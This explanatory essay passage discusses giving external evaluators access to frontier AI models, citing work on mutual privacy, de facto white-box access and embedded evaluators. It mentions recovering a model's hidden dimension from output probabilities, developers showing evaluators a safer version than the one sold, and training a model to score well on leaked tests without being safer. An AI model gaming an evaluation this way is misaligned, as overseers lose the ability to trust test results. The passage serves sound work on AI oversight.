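If the answer is a single letter and the company also supplies the probability of each possible next word, a single query gives the rate directly.

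Those probabilities can also reveal part of the model's design. If a model calculates scores for 100,000 possible next words from an internal list of only 8,000 numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only about 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts someone sends. Anyone who collects more than 8,000 complete lists of scores can work out the length of the internal list, which companies often keep secret. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of deeper access.

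Companies have other good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Stolen weights would give a competitor or a criminal the whole model. Details of safety filters help people get round them, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do, non-disclosure agreements and secure reading rooms can probably deal with most of these problems, as they do in other industries.

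They also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite evaluators without being required to. But these companies chose to give only limited access, so their invitations are weak evidence that full access would be worthwhile for them.

Some motives for secrecy deserve less sympathy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers may hide training data to defend themselves against copyright claims. A developer may also prefer not to identify model versions precisely, so that it can show evaluators a safer version and sell customers a more useful one.

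Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help honest companies and evaluators keep accurate records. A dishonest company could change the model and keep the identifier, so a hash of the weights would be better evidence.

Publication lets other people find mistakes and measure effects that the first auditor missed, as they did with New York's DNA software. Confidential access can still allow some replication, because a second appointed team could repeat the tests under the same terms if the company kept the old version available. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access, partly because it makes it harder for developers to select only their best results.

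Auditors can publish a full report without publishing the system, as Trail of Bits did with its review of WhatsApp's Private Processing. Readers couldn't repeat the tests, but they could see what Trail of Bits had examined, what it had left out and which problems Meta had chosen not to fix.

### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. If test questions are shared with a company, they may end up in its training data and contaminate later tests. If the company learns how the evaluator scores answers, it can train a model to score well without making the model safer. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, would be dangerous to publish.

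Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ be the evaluator's private information and the information the owner needs. The problem is mutual if both overlaps contain something:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

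An evaluator may need to inspect activations that the company considers secret, while the company wants to monitor the evaluator's requests for attempts to steal the model. Those requests contain the test questions, so the evaluator loses control of the test if the company records them, but the company may miss a theft if it doesn't. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements focus on the company's secrets and rarely protect the evaluator's.

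*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. For example, the evaluator might send the company a program that trains a lie-detecting probe on the model's activations and returns only the probe's score. This keeps the weights on the company's servers, but its weakness is that the company can read the program and the test questions unless something else hides them.

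Attested hardware could protect both sides, as in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues caution that such hardware still requires everyone involved to be online at once. They think privacy tools in general need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

A simpler option is to let evaluators work inside the company. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluations but considered them unfeasible in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model from training into service and check each new version, which a team visiting for one week to test one version can't do. But they would depend on the company for daily access, so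 their contracts should protect that access if they publish something the company dislikes.
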